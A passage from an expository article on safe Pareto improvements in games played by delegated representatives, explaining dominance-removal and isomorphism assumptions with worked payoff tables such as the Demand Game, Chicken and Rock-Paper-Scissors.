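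Apt stresses that the result depends on finiteness and cites work showing that it fails for infinite games. In some infinite games, Assumption 1 itself is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a player names any number below 1 and receives that number as her payoff. Each number she could name is strictly dominated by a higher one, so if she avoided dominated actions, she would have nothing to play.

### Commitment, further delegation and repeated play

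Strict dominance compares two actions while holding the other players' actions fixed. If a representative's choice can influence what the others do, this comparison no longer gives it a reason to reject the dominated action. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore say that, in most games, the assumption requires representatives who can neither make credible commitments of their own, nor delegate to further representatives, nor play the game repeatedly.

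In the Temptation Game, refraining is strictly dominated for the first robot. But if the robot itself could commit to refrain before the second robot chose, the second would leave access free, and the first robot's owner would get 4 instead of 1. Appointing a sub-representative bound to refrain would have the same effect. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a representative may cooperate in one round to secure cooperation in later rounds, although defecting strictly dominates cooperating in any single round.

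These abilities can undermine the earlier argument that replacing the Prisoner's Dilemma with compulsory cooperation is safe, which relied on the assumption that both representatives would otherwise defect. In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld summarize results, known as folk theorems, about players who can make commitments. In equilibrium, such players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone.

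In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such agreement has Player 2 always cooperate while Player 1 defects half the time. The expected payoffs are 3.5 for Player 1 and 2 for Player 2, who could guarantee 2 by defecting. If the representatives would have reached this agreement by default, requiring both players to cooperate would lower Player 1's expected payoff to 3. The guarantee therefore depends on the restriction to ordinary play, without further commitments.

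### Weak dominance leads to a contradiction

One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse for the player and is better in at least one case. It is tempting to extend Assumption 1 to weakly dominated actions, since a player gives up nothing by avoiding them. Osborne and Rubinstein use the following game to show that the order of removal then matters:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
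|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

For Player 1, M weakly dominates both T and B. Suppose we remove T first. Player 2 then gets 1 from L in row M and 0 in row B, but 1 from R in both rows. R now weakly dominates L, so we remove L. Only the right column is left, where Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 1.

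If we instead remove B first, rows T and M remain. Player 2 gets 1 from L in both rows, but from R gets 0 in T and 1 in M, so L weakly dominates R. Removing R leaves only the left column, where each player gets 1.

If Assumption 1 covered weak dominance, both sequences would give true correspondences. The sequence that starts by removing T assigns the empty set to every outcome in the left column, so Player 2's representative would never play L. The sequence that starts by removing B does the same for the right column, so the representative would never play R either, but L and R are the only actions available. Oesterheld and Conitzer use an argument of this kind to show that no representatives could satisfy the extended assumption in all games.

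Representatives can always avoid weakly dominated actions, because in every finite game each player has an action that no other action weakly dominates. Here Player 1's representative would play M, and Player 2's could play either column. The contradiction arises only when invariance is added, because it requires Player 2's representative to choose the same column in the full game, in the game without T and in the game without B. Her reason for playing L is that Player 1 might play T, and her reason for playing R is that Player 1 might play B, so removing either row removes one of those reasons.

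There is also less reason to avoid a weakly dominated action than a strictly dominated one. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that an action that is weakly but not strictly dominated is a best response to some belief. For example, a player who is certain that her opponent will choose L loses nothing by playing T instead of M.

### Dominance by mixed strategies

A mixed strategy chooses among a player's actions at random with fixed probabilities. It strictly dominates an action if its expected payoff is higher whatever the other players do. In another game from Osborne and Rubinstein, no single action strictly dominates another, but a mixed strategy does:

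| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays M** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Playing T and M with probability 1/2 each gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, while B gives only 1. Once we remove B, R strictly dominates L. Once we also remove L, M strictly dominates T, which leaves only (M, R). We cannot remove any action from this game under Assumption 1 in its usual form.

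The order of removal does not matter for this kind of dominance either, so Oesterheld and Conitzer say they could have based their assumption on it. The representatives don't have to randomize. In a finite game, a mixed strategy strictly dominates an action exactly when the action is not a best response to any belief about the other players. (Oesterheld and Conitzer also remark that in two-player games, repeated strict dominance removes exactly the actions that rational beliefs cannot justify. This is true of dominance by mixed strategies, but not of the dominance by single actions in their Assumption 1. In the game above, Assumption 1 leaves B in place, although no belief justifies it.)

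Allowing mixed strategies can make the assumption much more demanding. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets a bonus of, say, 5, and the other loses the same amount. If both name the same number, they each receive that number.

Osborne and Rubinstein show that a mixed strategy strictly dominates 300, although no single action does. For example, 299 does no better than 300 when the other player names 200. They also show that 300 is the only number we can remove at first. After that we can remove 299, then 298, and so on until only 180 is left. This takes 120 rounds, and each round requires another layer of knowledge about the other player's rationality.

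In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much mixed dominance affects the search for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. When they removed only actions that a single action dominates, 6.4% of the games had an SPI of the Demand Game type. With mixed dominance, the share rose to 8.5%. Across the eight types of SPI they tested, the relative increase ranged from 11% to 54%.

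Removing more actions helps because the new game then has fewer outcomes to improve on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that it can also leave nothing to improve. In the game above, (M, R) gives both players their highest possible payoff. If we remove only actions that a single action dominates, an agreement to play (M, R) is an SPI, because the representatives might otherwise do worse. If we also remove actions that a mixed strategy dominates, the representatives would play (M, R) anyway, so nobody can gain.

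### Duplicate actions

With the standard assumptions, a correspondence links each outcome to one counterpart or to none. Oesterheld and Conitzer show why this can be too restrictive with a variant of the Demand Game. Aliceland gets an extra action, DM', with the same payoffs as DM for both countries whenever Bobbesia has an army. Against an unarmed Bobbesia its payoffs may differ slightly. Suppose they are as follows:

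| | Bobbesia plays DM | Bobbesia plays RM | Bobbesia plays DL | Bobbesia plays RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland plays DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland plays DM'** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 4, −5 | 6, −5 |

Strict dominance still removes DL and RL for both countries. After that, DM and DM' are duplicates, so neither strictly dominates the other. Aliceland has three actions in the reduced game but only DL and RL in the usual replacement, so the two games are not isomorphic. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their two assumptions no longer yield any useful SPI.

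They suggest a further assumption that lets us remove one of two duplicate actions. Removing DM' gives a many-to-one correspondence that links both (DM, DM) and (DM', DM) to (DM, DM), and both (DM, RM) and (DM', RM) to (DM, RM). We cannot assign the empty set to DM', because Alice's commission has no reason to avoid it. The rest of the argument for the new Demand Game then works as before.

Assumption 1 does not imply that duplicates are irrelevant. A representative could discard strictly dominated actions, then favor the set of payoffs that appears most often among the rest, and break ties by choosing the action with the highest worst-case payoff. With DM' in the game, she makes a demand, because two of her three remaining actions have the payoffs of a demand. Without DM', she plays RM, because its worst payoff is 0 and a demand's is −3. An original player who removes duplicates has to rule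 out representatives like her.

Another solution is to change the new game and leave the original alone. In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider letting the original players offer their representatives several copies of an action, possibly with different assigned payoffs. Aliceland could then give its commission two copies of DL and one of RL. This makes the new game isomorphic to the three-action reduced game, so the standard assumptions are enough. In the random games, copying raised the share with an SPI of this type from 6.4% to 7.4%.

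### Nice weak dominance

The economists Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels proposed a restricted form of weak dominance that avoids the earlier contradiction. In Apt's definition, one action nicely weakly dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, whenever the two actions give their own player the same payoff, they also give every other player the same payoff.

In the game with rows T, M and B, M nicely weakly dominates both T and B. Against L, for instance, T and M both give each player 1. But after we remove T, R does not nicely weakly dominate L, because when Player 1 plays M, Player 2 gets 1 from either column while Player 1 gets 1 in one column and 2 in the other. Removal therefore stops after we remove T and B, in either order, and both columns survive.

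For nice weak dominance, the order of removal does not matter except for duplicates and the names of actions. The Demand Game with DM' shows why this exception matters. If we first remove Bobbesia's DL, DM' is never worse than DM against the remaining actions and gives 6 instead of 5 against RL, so we can remove DM. If we first remove Bobbesia's RL instead, DM' is never better than DM and gives 4 instead of 5 against DL, so we can remove DM'. After we remove the other unarmed actions, both sequences end in the same version of Chicken, except that the demand is called DM' in one and DM in the other.

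If we assumed that representatives never play an action removed in this way, we would have to conclude that Alice's commission plays neither DM nor DM', and so always leaves the desert to Bobbesia, merely because it has two ways of claiming the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an assumption based on nice weak dominance cannot rule out that the removed action is played in the original game. It has to link that action to the one that replaces it, as with duplicates.

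### Reduction functions

In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld separate the idea of reducing a game from any particular kind of dominance. They define a reduction function Red, which takes any game G to a game Red(G) with the same payoffs and some or all of the same actions. It must satisfy two conditions:

1. Red(Red(G)) = Red(G) for every game G.
2. If φ is an isomorphism from G to G', then φ, restricted to the outcomes of Red(G), is an isomorphism from Red(G) to Red(G').

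The first condition means that a reduced game needs no further reduction. A rule that carries out only one round of removal violates this condition. In the Temptation Game, such a rule would remove refraining the first time we applied it and free access the second time.

The second condition means that the reduction cannot depend on the actions' names or the scale of the payoffs. Without it, simply renaming actions could count as a safe Pareto improvement under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's definition. For example, suppose a rule repeatedly removes whichever weakly dominated action comes first in the alphabet. In the game with rows T, M and B, it removes B and then R, which leaves payoffs of 1 and 1. If we rename T as A and B as Z, the rule removes A and then L, which leaves payoffs of 2 and 1, a gain of 1 for Player 1.

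Repeated removal of strictly dominated actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld use unless they state otherwise, meets both conditions, as does the version with mixed strategies. Renaming actions doesn't change which ones are dominated, and neither does multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

The definition even allows a form of weak dominance. Apt mentions a procedure that removes every dominated action of every player in each round, which gives a unique result even when the order of single removals matters. Applied to weak dominance, this procedure reduces the game with rows T, M and B to row M with both columns. The procedure satisfies both conditions but not invariance for single removals. If we delete T beforehand, it removes B and L together and leaves only (M, R). Deleting an action that Player 1's representative would never play therefore changes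 the prediction for Player 2's representative.

Even if a reduction function satisfies both conditions, the original players still need a reason to think that their representatives would play G as they would play Red(G). A function that never removes anything also satisfies the conditions.

A reduction function also cannot remove just one of two exact duplicates. In the Demand Game with DM', after strict dominance has removed DL and RL, swapping DM and DM' is an isomorphism from the game to itself. By the second condition, the swap must also map the reduced game to itself, which it would not do if the reduced game contained DM but not DM'. A reduction function must therefore keep both duplicates or remove both, so an SPI of the usual type on this game requires a second copy of DL.

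## The assumption that isomorphic games are played isomorphically

Removing dominated actions from the Demand Game leaves a version of Chicken played with armies. The parliaments want their commissions to play a version with leaders instead, and Assumption 1 cannot connect the two. For this step, Oesterheld and Conitzer use Assumption 2 of their 2022 paper. Let G and G' be isomorphic games without strictly dominated actions. Then

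G ∼φ G' for some isomorphism φ from G to G'.

An isomorphism assigns exactly one outcome of G' to each outcome of G, so the assumption amounts to Π(G') = φ(Π(G)) with certainty. The word "some" matters only if the games are isomorphic in more than one way, and the two versions of Chicken have only one isomorphism.

### What the representatives have to ignore

An isomorphism preserves incentives. Suppose player i switches from action aᵢ to action bᵢ while the others keep to a₋ᵢ. By the definition of isomorphism, her gain in G is

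uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = λᵢ [u'ᵢ(φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) − u'ᵢ(φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))].

The constant cᵢ cancels and λᵢ is positive, so switching actions raises player i's utility in G exactly when the matching switch raises it in G'. The two games therefore have matching best responses, dominated actions and Nash equilibria.

Matching equilibria are not enough for safety, because the commissions could play an equilibrium in the new game that doesn't match the one they would play in the old game. The argument against this is that they need some reason to pick one equilibrium over another, and if that reason lies in the incentives, it applies equally to the matching equilibrium of the other game. Their play would have to change because of something an isomorphism leaves out, such as the names of the actions or the story behind them. Assumption 2 requires representatives to ignore all such things. For example,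 it must not matter to Alice's commission that DM is an invasion and DL is a visit by a politician.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players' beliefs carry over in the same way, which helps when their forecasts conflict. In their token game for Chicken with Concede, a payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so every payoff moves halfway towards 5. A player who is certain that they will dare and the other will swerve expects 5 in both games. Even if each player is certain of being the one who dares, neither expects to lose from the change, and a player with any doubt expects to gain.

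The representatives also have to ignore the size of the stakes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which side payments between the players change only Player 1's payoffs:

| Player 1, Player 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, Swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 1 has no more reason to dare in the new game, even though a crash is less bad for her. Each of her new payoffs is 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, so the potential gain from daring shrinks in the same proportion as the potential loss. Let p be the probability she assigns to Player 2 daring. In the original game, daring gives her 10 less than swerving if Player 2 dares and 3 more if Player 2 swerves, so daring is better on average if 10p < 3(1 − p), or p < 3/13. In the new game, the condition is 8p < 2.4(1 −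 p), which again gives p < 3/13.

Suppose instead that the agreement raised Player 1's crash payoff to −6 and left her other payoffs unchanged. No payoff would fall, but she would now do better by daring whenever p < 3/10. She might then dare where she would have swerved, and if Player 2 dared as well, his payoff would drop from 5 to −9. A change that lowers no payoff can therefore still be unsafe.

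This arithmetic works for utilities but not always for money, which matters if contracts pay the commissions according to the assigned table. Suppose a representative's utility is the square root of her payment. She is indifferent between $1 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $4. If her contract adds $5 to every payment, she prefers the gamble, because (√5 + √9)/2 is about 2.62 and √6 is about 2.45. Two tables of payments can therefore be isomorphic in dollars and still give her different incentives. Assumption 2 also rules out representatives who reach a different answer because they think harder when more is at stake.

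Because each player has a separate scale factor, Assumption 2 also requires that the representatives not base their choices on comparisons between one player's payoff and another's. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, they get 1 and 3, and otherwise they get nothing. A sponsor offers to double Player 2's payoffs. The new game is isomorphic to the old one and no payoff falls, so the offer is safe under Assumption 2. But if the representatives maximize the total payoff, they choose A in the original game, where the totals are 5 for A and 4 for B, and B in the new game, where the totals are 6 and 7. The offer then lowers Player 1's payoff from 4 to 1.

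People do compare payoffs between players. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Standard theory predicts that the second player gets almost nothing, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that experiments often end in an equal split. An isomorphism need not preserve equality between players' payoffs, so negotiators who look for equal splits may treat isomorphic games differently. One can reply that a taste for fairness belongs in the payoffs, in which case the games may no longer be isomorphic. That reply is less convincing for representatives, because their payoffs come from their instructions and don't include tastes of their own.

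Finally, the source of the payoffs must not matter. Each commission has to avoid a clash of leaders as firmly as it would have avoided a war, even though the clash is bad only because of its instructions. It also has to expect the other commission to do the same.

### Why the assumption covers only reduced games

A strictly dominated action can make two games look more different than they are. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which each player has a fourth action, Resign, that always pays less than losing. In the first version, a player who resigns also gives the opponent $10 if the opponent played Rock. In the second, the opponent gets the $10 for playing Paper.

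Because of the $10, an isomorphism from the first version to the second has to match Rock with Paper. Paper beats Rock and Scissors beats Paper, so it also has to match Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If Assumption 2 covered these games, a representative who would play Rock in the first version would have to play Paper in the second. But by Assumption 1 she plays both versions as she would play ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, so she chooses the same action in both, and the two assumptions would contradict each other.

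This argument treats Rock as the same action in both versions. In their December 2021 draft, Oesterheld and Conitzer say more cautiously that a general version of Assumption 2 "threatens to yield a contradiction", depending on formal details such as what kind of objects actions are. They kept the restriction to reduced games in 2025, as did Sauerberg and Oesterheld in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

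We lose little by restricting Assumption 2 to reduced games. If φ is an isomorphism between two unreduced games, it is also an isomorphism between their reduced games. When the reduced games have no other isomorphism, Assumption 2 links them by φ, and Assumption 1 extends the link to the unreduced games. The argument fails only if removing actions creates a new symmetry, as removing Resign does.

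### The Complicated Temptation Game

In the Demand Game, both parliaments change their instructions. Assumption 2 can also support a change by one player alone, but this works only if the other player's payoffs happen to fit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is the Complicated Temptation Game, the version of the two-robot story in which the robots also choose projects. Robot 1 again steals (T) or refrains (R), and Robot 2 controls access (C) or leaves it free (F). Each robot also picks Project 1 or Project 2, and both owners do better if the robots pick the same one. The table shows the payoffs from the December 2021 draft, with Robot 1's actions in the columns, Robot 2's in the rows, and Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

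| | T1 | T2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **F1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 3, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **F2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |

(In this table Player 1 does better from Project 2. In the published text she prefers Project 1, and her payoffs of 2 and 4 change places. The argument is the same.)

As in the simpler Temptation Game, dominance removes refraining and then free access. The reduced game is the top left corner, where dominance does not determine which project the robots choose.

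If Player 1 only committed her robot not to steal, the robots would choose projects according to the true payoffs in the bottom right corner. R1 would then give Robot 1 a payoff of 3 whichever project Robot 2 chose, whereas T1 gives it 2 or 1 in the original game. A cautious robot that compares worst possible payoffs would be indifferent between T1 and T2 but would prefer R1 to R2. The robots might therefore move from Project 2, which would have given Player 1 a payoff of 4, to Project 1, which gives her 3. Player 2 has the opposite worry, that the robots might move from Project 1 to Project 2 and reduce his payoff from 4 to 3.

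To prevent this, Player 1 also assigns her robot new payoffs, copied from the top left corner. Player 2's robot keeps all its actions and its true payoffs. In the new game F1 and F2 strictly dominate C1 and C2, which leaves four outcomes:

| Original outcome | Payoffs | Matching outcome | Payoffs the robots play for | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 2, 4 | R1, F1 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
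| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C2 | 4, 2 | R2, F2 | 4, 3 | 5, 3 |

Robot 1's payoffs are the same in the second and fourth columns by design. In every row, Robot 2's payoff is 1 higher in the fourth column than in the second, so the two reduced games are isomorphic with λ₂ = 1 and c₂ = −1.

The proof uses Assumption 1 to link the original and new games to their respective reduced games, and Assumption 2 to link the two reduced games. Inverting the correspondence between the new game and its reduced game then gives a correspondence from the original game to the new one. On the true payoffs, both players gain in every row. The improvement is therefore strict under every Π that satisfies the assumptions, unlike the one in the Demand Game.

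Player 1 can adjust only her own robot's payoffs, so she relies on Player 2's payoffs differing by a constant between the two games. If (R2, F2) gave Player 2 a payoff of 4 instead of 3, he would gain even more from that outcome, but his payoffs would go from 4, 1, 1 and 2 to 5, 2, 2 and 4. No scale factor and constant turn the first list into the second, so Assumption 2 would not apply.

Player 1 could instead simply commit her robot to R2. Player 2's best response is F2, which gives her 5, her highest payoff from any outcome without theft. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that she often cannot count on a best response. If the robots would otherwise have chosen Project 1, Player 2 loses 1 from her commitment. He may have committed himself to retaliate against such moves, or want a reputation for resisting them. He has no such reason to resist a change that leaves him better off whatever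 the default would have been.

### Representatives who follow a book

Assumption 1 becomes impossible to satisfy when extended to weak dominance, so we should check that Assumptions 1 and 2 are consistent with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this by describing representatives who satisfy both.

Each representative owns a book. Every page describes one reduced game, with numbered actions, and recommends one action to the book's owner. Every reduced game is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book, so the book needs infinitely many pages. All the books contain the same games, but their recommendations may differ.

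To play a game, a representative first removes strictly dominated actions until none are left. She then finds the page with a game isomorphic to the reduced game, translates her actions into the numbers on the page, and plays the action the book recommends. If several translations are possible, all representatives use the same fixed rule to choose one.

These representatives satisfy Assumption 1. Removing a strictly dominated action from a game doesn't change its reduced game, because the order of removal doesn't matter. The representatives therefore turn to the same page whether or not the game includes the dominated action, and make the same choices.

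They also satisfy Assumption 2. If G and G' are reduced and isomorphic, they share a page. Let α be the translation from G to that page and β the translation from G' to it. Suppose the representatives play a in G and a' in G'. Both outcomes translate into the outcome recommended on that page, so α(a) = β(a'), and hence a' = β⁻¹(α(a)). Since α and β are isomorphisms, β⁻¹ ∘ α is an isomorphism from G to G'.

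In the Demand Game, for example, both commissions turn to the page for Chicken. Suppose action 1 on that page stands for DM in the original game and for DL in the new one, and both books recommend action 1. Then the commissions would go to war in the original game, but in the new game they both send their leaders.

The assumptions allow a book to give terrible advice for the original game. It may recommend actions that do not form an equilibrium, or that form the worst one. One game pays each player 10 if both choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 2, and nothing if they choose differently. The books could recommend action 2 to both players, or a different action to each. The representatives only have to avoid dominated actions and be consistent across isomorphic games.

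Skill does not guarantee consistency either. Two negotiators might reach an equilibrium in every game, but always choose the one in which Player 1's action comes first in the alphabet. If we rename her actions, they may switch to the other equilibrium, which violates Assumption 2. So parliaments that trust their commissions' judgement still need a separate reason to believe Assumption 2.

A fixed recommendation seems strange for Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a good player is unpredictable. The 2021 draft suggests that the randomizing happened when the book was printed, and that a book for repeated use could contain a list of random actions for each page. The same random choice then determines play in both games. Representatives who randomized separately in each game might not produce matching outcomes, even if they used identical probabilities.

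One could build a software representative along these lines without an infinite book. The program would remove dominated actions, rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and order the actions by a rule that depends only on the payoffs. Removing Concede from Chicken with Concede leaves the payoffs −9, 1, 3 and 5, which become 0, 5/7, 6/7 and 1. In the token game, −2, 3, 4 and 5 become the same four numbers. Whatever method the program used to choose an action, its input would be the same for both games. If the method were deterministic and the other side's program worked in the same way, Assumption 2 would hold for these games by construction.

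### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

A theory of equilibrium selection recommends an equilibrium for every game. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked on such a theory, and one of their requirements, called invariance, was that isomorphic games should have matching solutions. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite their discussion of invariance as a forerunner of Assumption 2, and mention that researchers have considered similar ideas for teams of machine-learning agents with a common goal.

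Assumption 2 is weaker than Harsanyi and Selten's requirements in that the representatives need not play an equilibrium and the original players need not know which theory the representatives follow. But it is stronger when a theory selects an equilibrium in which players randomize, because it requires the actual outcomes to match, whereas invariance only requires the probabilities to match.

Invariance is attractive for a theory whose only input is the payoff table, since the table gives no grounds for distinguishing isomorphic games. Real representatives know much more about their situation than the table contains, and may do better by using the extra information.

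### Focal points

Suppose two people must each say "heads" or "tails" without consulting each other, and each wins 1 if they say the same word. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either word, but the two can still match if both find "heads" the more natural answer. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. People choose it because of names, customs or shared history, which an isomorphism ignores.

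If we now replace the words with two unfamiliar symbols and raise the prize to 1.1, the new game is isomorphic to the old one. Whichever way we pair the words with the symbols, a match in the old game corresponds to a match in the new one. Two people who would have succeeded with the words may well fail with the symbols, and get 0 instead of 1, although Assumption 2 implies that they will succeed.

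Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the objection and reply that if context affects play, the description of the game should include it along with the actions and payoffs. Assumption 2 would then either not apply to games with relevant context, or apply only if one translates the context as well as the actions. They do not formalize context, and assume that none of it is relevant to the representatives' decisions.

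If we choose the first option and exclude games with relevant context, the assumption becomes hard to apply. For example, two countries disputing a desert have a border, a history and a reputation, any of which might suggest who should yield. The assumption also becomes hard to refute, because whenever representatives played two isomorphic games differently, a defender could say that some relevant context must have differed. To avoid this, the original players have to decide beforehand which features matter.

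The second option is more promising, because context often carries over. Suppose a river separates the desert from Bobbesia, and both commissions find it natural for Aliceland to have the desert. They would expect Aliceland to demand and Bobbesia to refrain, whether an army or a leader made the demand. Context matters, but it leads to matching outcomes, so the new game is still safe.

The assumption can fail when context affects the two games differently. Suppose Bobbesia has a famous army, while Aliceland has a president who is known never to back down in person. In the game with armies, both commissions might expect Aliceland to yield, which gives Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia 2. In the game with leaders, they might expect Bobbesia to yield, which gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. The payoff tables are still isomorphic, but Bobbesia gets 2 less with leaders than with armies.

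To rule out such cases, the parliaments need to know what their commissions would find natural in each game. This is less than predicting how the commissions will play, but safe Pareto improvements were supposed to make this kind of knowledge about their reasoning unnecessary. The parliaments also cannot make the context identical, because the new game follows an agreement to leave the armies at home and the commissions know that their payoffs are partly fictitious. If every difference in context disqualified a new game, none would qualify, so the parliaments have to judge that these particular differences will not affect play.

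In the Demand Game, the judgement does not matter if the default is war, since any outcome of the new game is better than war. If one country would have yielded or both would have refrained, context can do harm by changing the outcome, for example by changing which country yields. The parliaments can reduce this risk by choosing labels that resemble the original actions. Sending a leader to claim the desert is still recognizably a demand, while two arbitrary symbols would preserve less of the original situation.

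Assumption 2 also conflicts with one reason for delegating. A program that discards all labels satisfies the assumption, but it cannot use the word "heads" to coordinate with another player. The parliaments may have appointed an experienced negotiator because she is good at reading such cues. The more her success depends on these cues, the less the parliaments can infer from the payoffs alone about how she would play an isomorphic game.

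In their experiments on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld count how often a suitable isomorphic game exists. They assume that the players would play it isomorphically, so the experiments do not test that assumption. A direct test would give the same representatives the same payoffs under two descriptions, without letting the first game influence the second. This is difficult with people, because they remember what they did. With software, one can start two copies from the same state, with the same random numbers, and give each copy a different description. One has to compare the outcomes pair by pair, because the totals can be equal even when the winner changes.

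## Games that are isomorphic in more than one way

Assumption 2 requires play in two isomorphic games to match under some isomorphism. The two versions of Chicken have only one isomorphism, which determines which outcomes match. Games with interchangeable actions have several isomorphisms, and researchers have stated the assumption for such games in three ways. Two of these support the safety argument. The third is too weak, because under it a supposedly safe change can leave every player worse off.

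### Why the isomorphisms cannot all hold at once

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the problem with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock for both players preserves all wins, draws and losses, so this rotation is an isomorphism from the game to itself. But if play had to match under the rotation, a representative who plays Rock would have to play Paper in the same game.

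The rules for correspondences give the same result. The identity rule links each outcome only to itself, and the rotation links it only to a different outcome. If both correspondences held, the intersection rule would assign the empty set to each of the nine outcomes, so the representatives could not reach any of them.

Using a second copy of the game with new action names does not help. Three isomorphisms map Rock-Paper-Scissors to the copy, and each sends (Rock, Rock) to a different draw. The representatives can reach only one of these draws.

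We can tell whether a game has this problem without looking at any other game. If φ and ψ are different isomorphisms from G to G', then applying φ and then ψ⁻¹ renames G's own actions without changing its payoffs. Such a renaming is impossible if one player gets a different payoff in every outcome, as Aliceland does in Chicken (−3, 2, 0 and 1). The problem also does not arise in the random games in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments. They drew every payoff independently from a continuous range, so two payoffs are equal with probability zero.

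Chicken is symmetric between the two countries, but swapping them doesn't count as an isomorphism, because an isomorphism renames actions and leaves the players in place. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that some other researchers let isomorphisms permute the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't allow this, because "Player i" is the same person or company in both games. The safety argument needs this restriction because, if isomorphisms could swap the countries, one isomorphism would match (DM, RM) with (RL, DL), and Aliceland's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

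### Three versions of the assumption

In all three versions, G and G' are isomorphic games without strictly dominated actions. An isomorphism φ consists of a renaming φᵢ for each player i.

The *fixed version* is Assumption 2 of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper. There is an isomorphism φ such that

Π(G') = φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

The original players need not know which isomorphism this is, but the same one has to work whatever the representatives do in G.

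The *joint version* comes from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld collect the images of an outcome under all isomorphisms into one set and assume that G ∼Φ G', where

Φ(a) = {φ(a) : φ is an isomorphism from G to G'}.

A single isomorphism still has to translate all the players' actions together, but it may be a different one in different cases.

The *separate version* is in Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper. They assume that G ∼I G', where

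I(a) = {φ₁(a₁) : φ is an isomorphism} × … × {φₙ(aₙ) : φ is an isomorphism}.

Here each player's action in G' must be the image of that player's action in G under some isomorphism, but the isomorphism may differ between players.

A small coordination game shows how the versions differ. In G, two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. In G', the actions are A' and B', and each player gets 0.5 more in every outcome, so 1.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. There are two isomorphisms from G to G'. One maps A to A' and B to B' for both players, and the other maps A to B' and B to A' for both. Using one mapping for Player 1 and the other for Player 2 would not give an isomorphism, because it would turn matches into mismatches.

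| Version | Possible counterparts of (A, A) | Possible counterparts of (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (A', A') or (B', B'), depending on which isomorphism holds | (A', B') or (B', A'), depending on which isomorphism holds |
| Joint | (A', A') or (B', B') | (A', B') or (B', A') |
| Separate | all four outcomes | all four outcomes |

The fixed version implies the joint version. If Π(G') is certain to equal φ(Π(G)) for one particular φ, it is certain to be in the set of images of Π(G) under all isomorphisms. The joint version implies the separate version. If Π(G) = a and Π(G') = φ(a) for some isomorphism φ, then each player i plays φᵢ(aᵢ) in G'. This action is in the i-th set of the product, so the outcome is in I(a). Both steps are cases of the coarsening rule, since they only add members to the sets.

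Sauerberg and Oesterheld call their version substantively equivalent to the 2022 one. This is correct if Π is a definite but unknown rule, as in their paper. Each candidate for Π then gives one outcome in G and one in G', and an isomorphism that links these two outcomes satisfies both versions.

The joint version can hold without the fixed version if Π(G) is random, as the 2022 paper allows. Suppose the representatives always match in the coordination game, but decide by a shared coin toss which action to match on, and would toss the coin anew for G'. Every match in G corresponds to a match in G', so the joint version holds. But each of the two isomorphisms maps the outcome of G to that of G' only half the time, so the fixed version fails.

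The joint version is also easier to use in derivations, because it is a single correspondence that we can chain or intersect with others. Under the fixed version, we know only that one of several correspondences holds. In their 2022 proofs, Oesterheld and Conitzer write G ∼φ G' for whichever isomorphism φ they have found, and explain that this is shorthand for saying that some isomorphism holds. If we read the shorthand literally, we would get the contradiction in Rock-Paper-Scissors again.

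### Why it does not matter which isomorphism holds

Lemma 4 of the 2022 paper shows that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, then all of them are. In that case, the original players can be sure that they will not be made worse off, even if they do not know which isomorphism holds.

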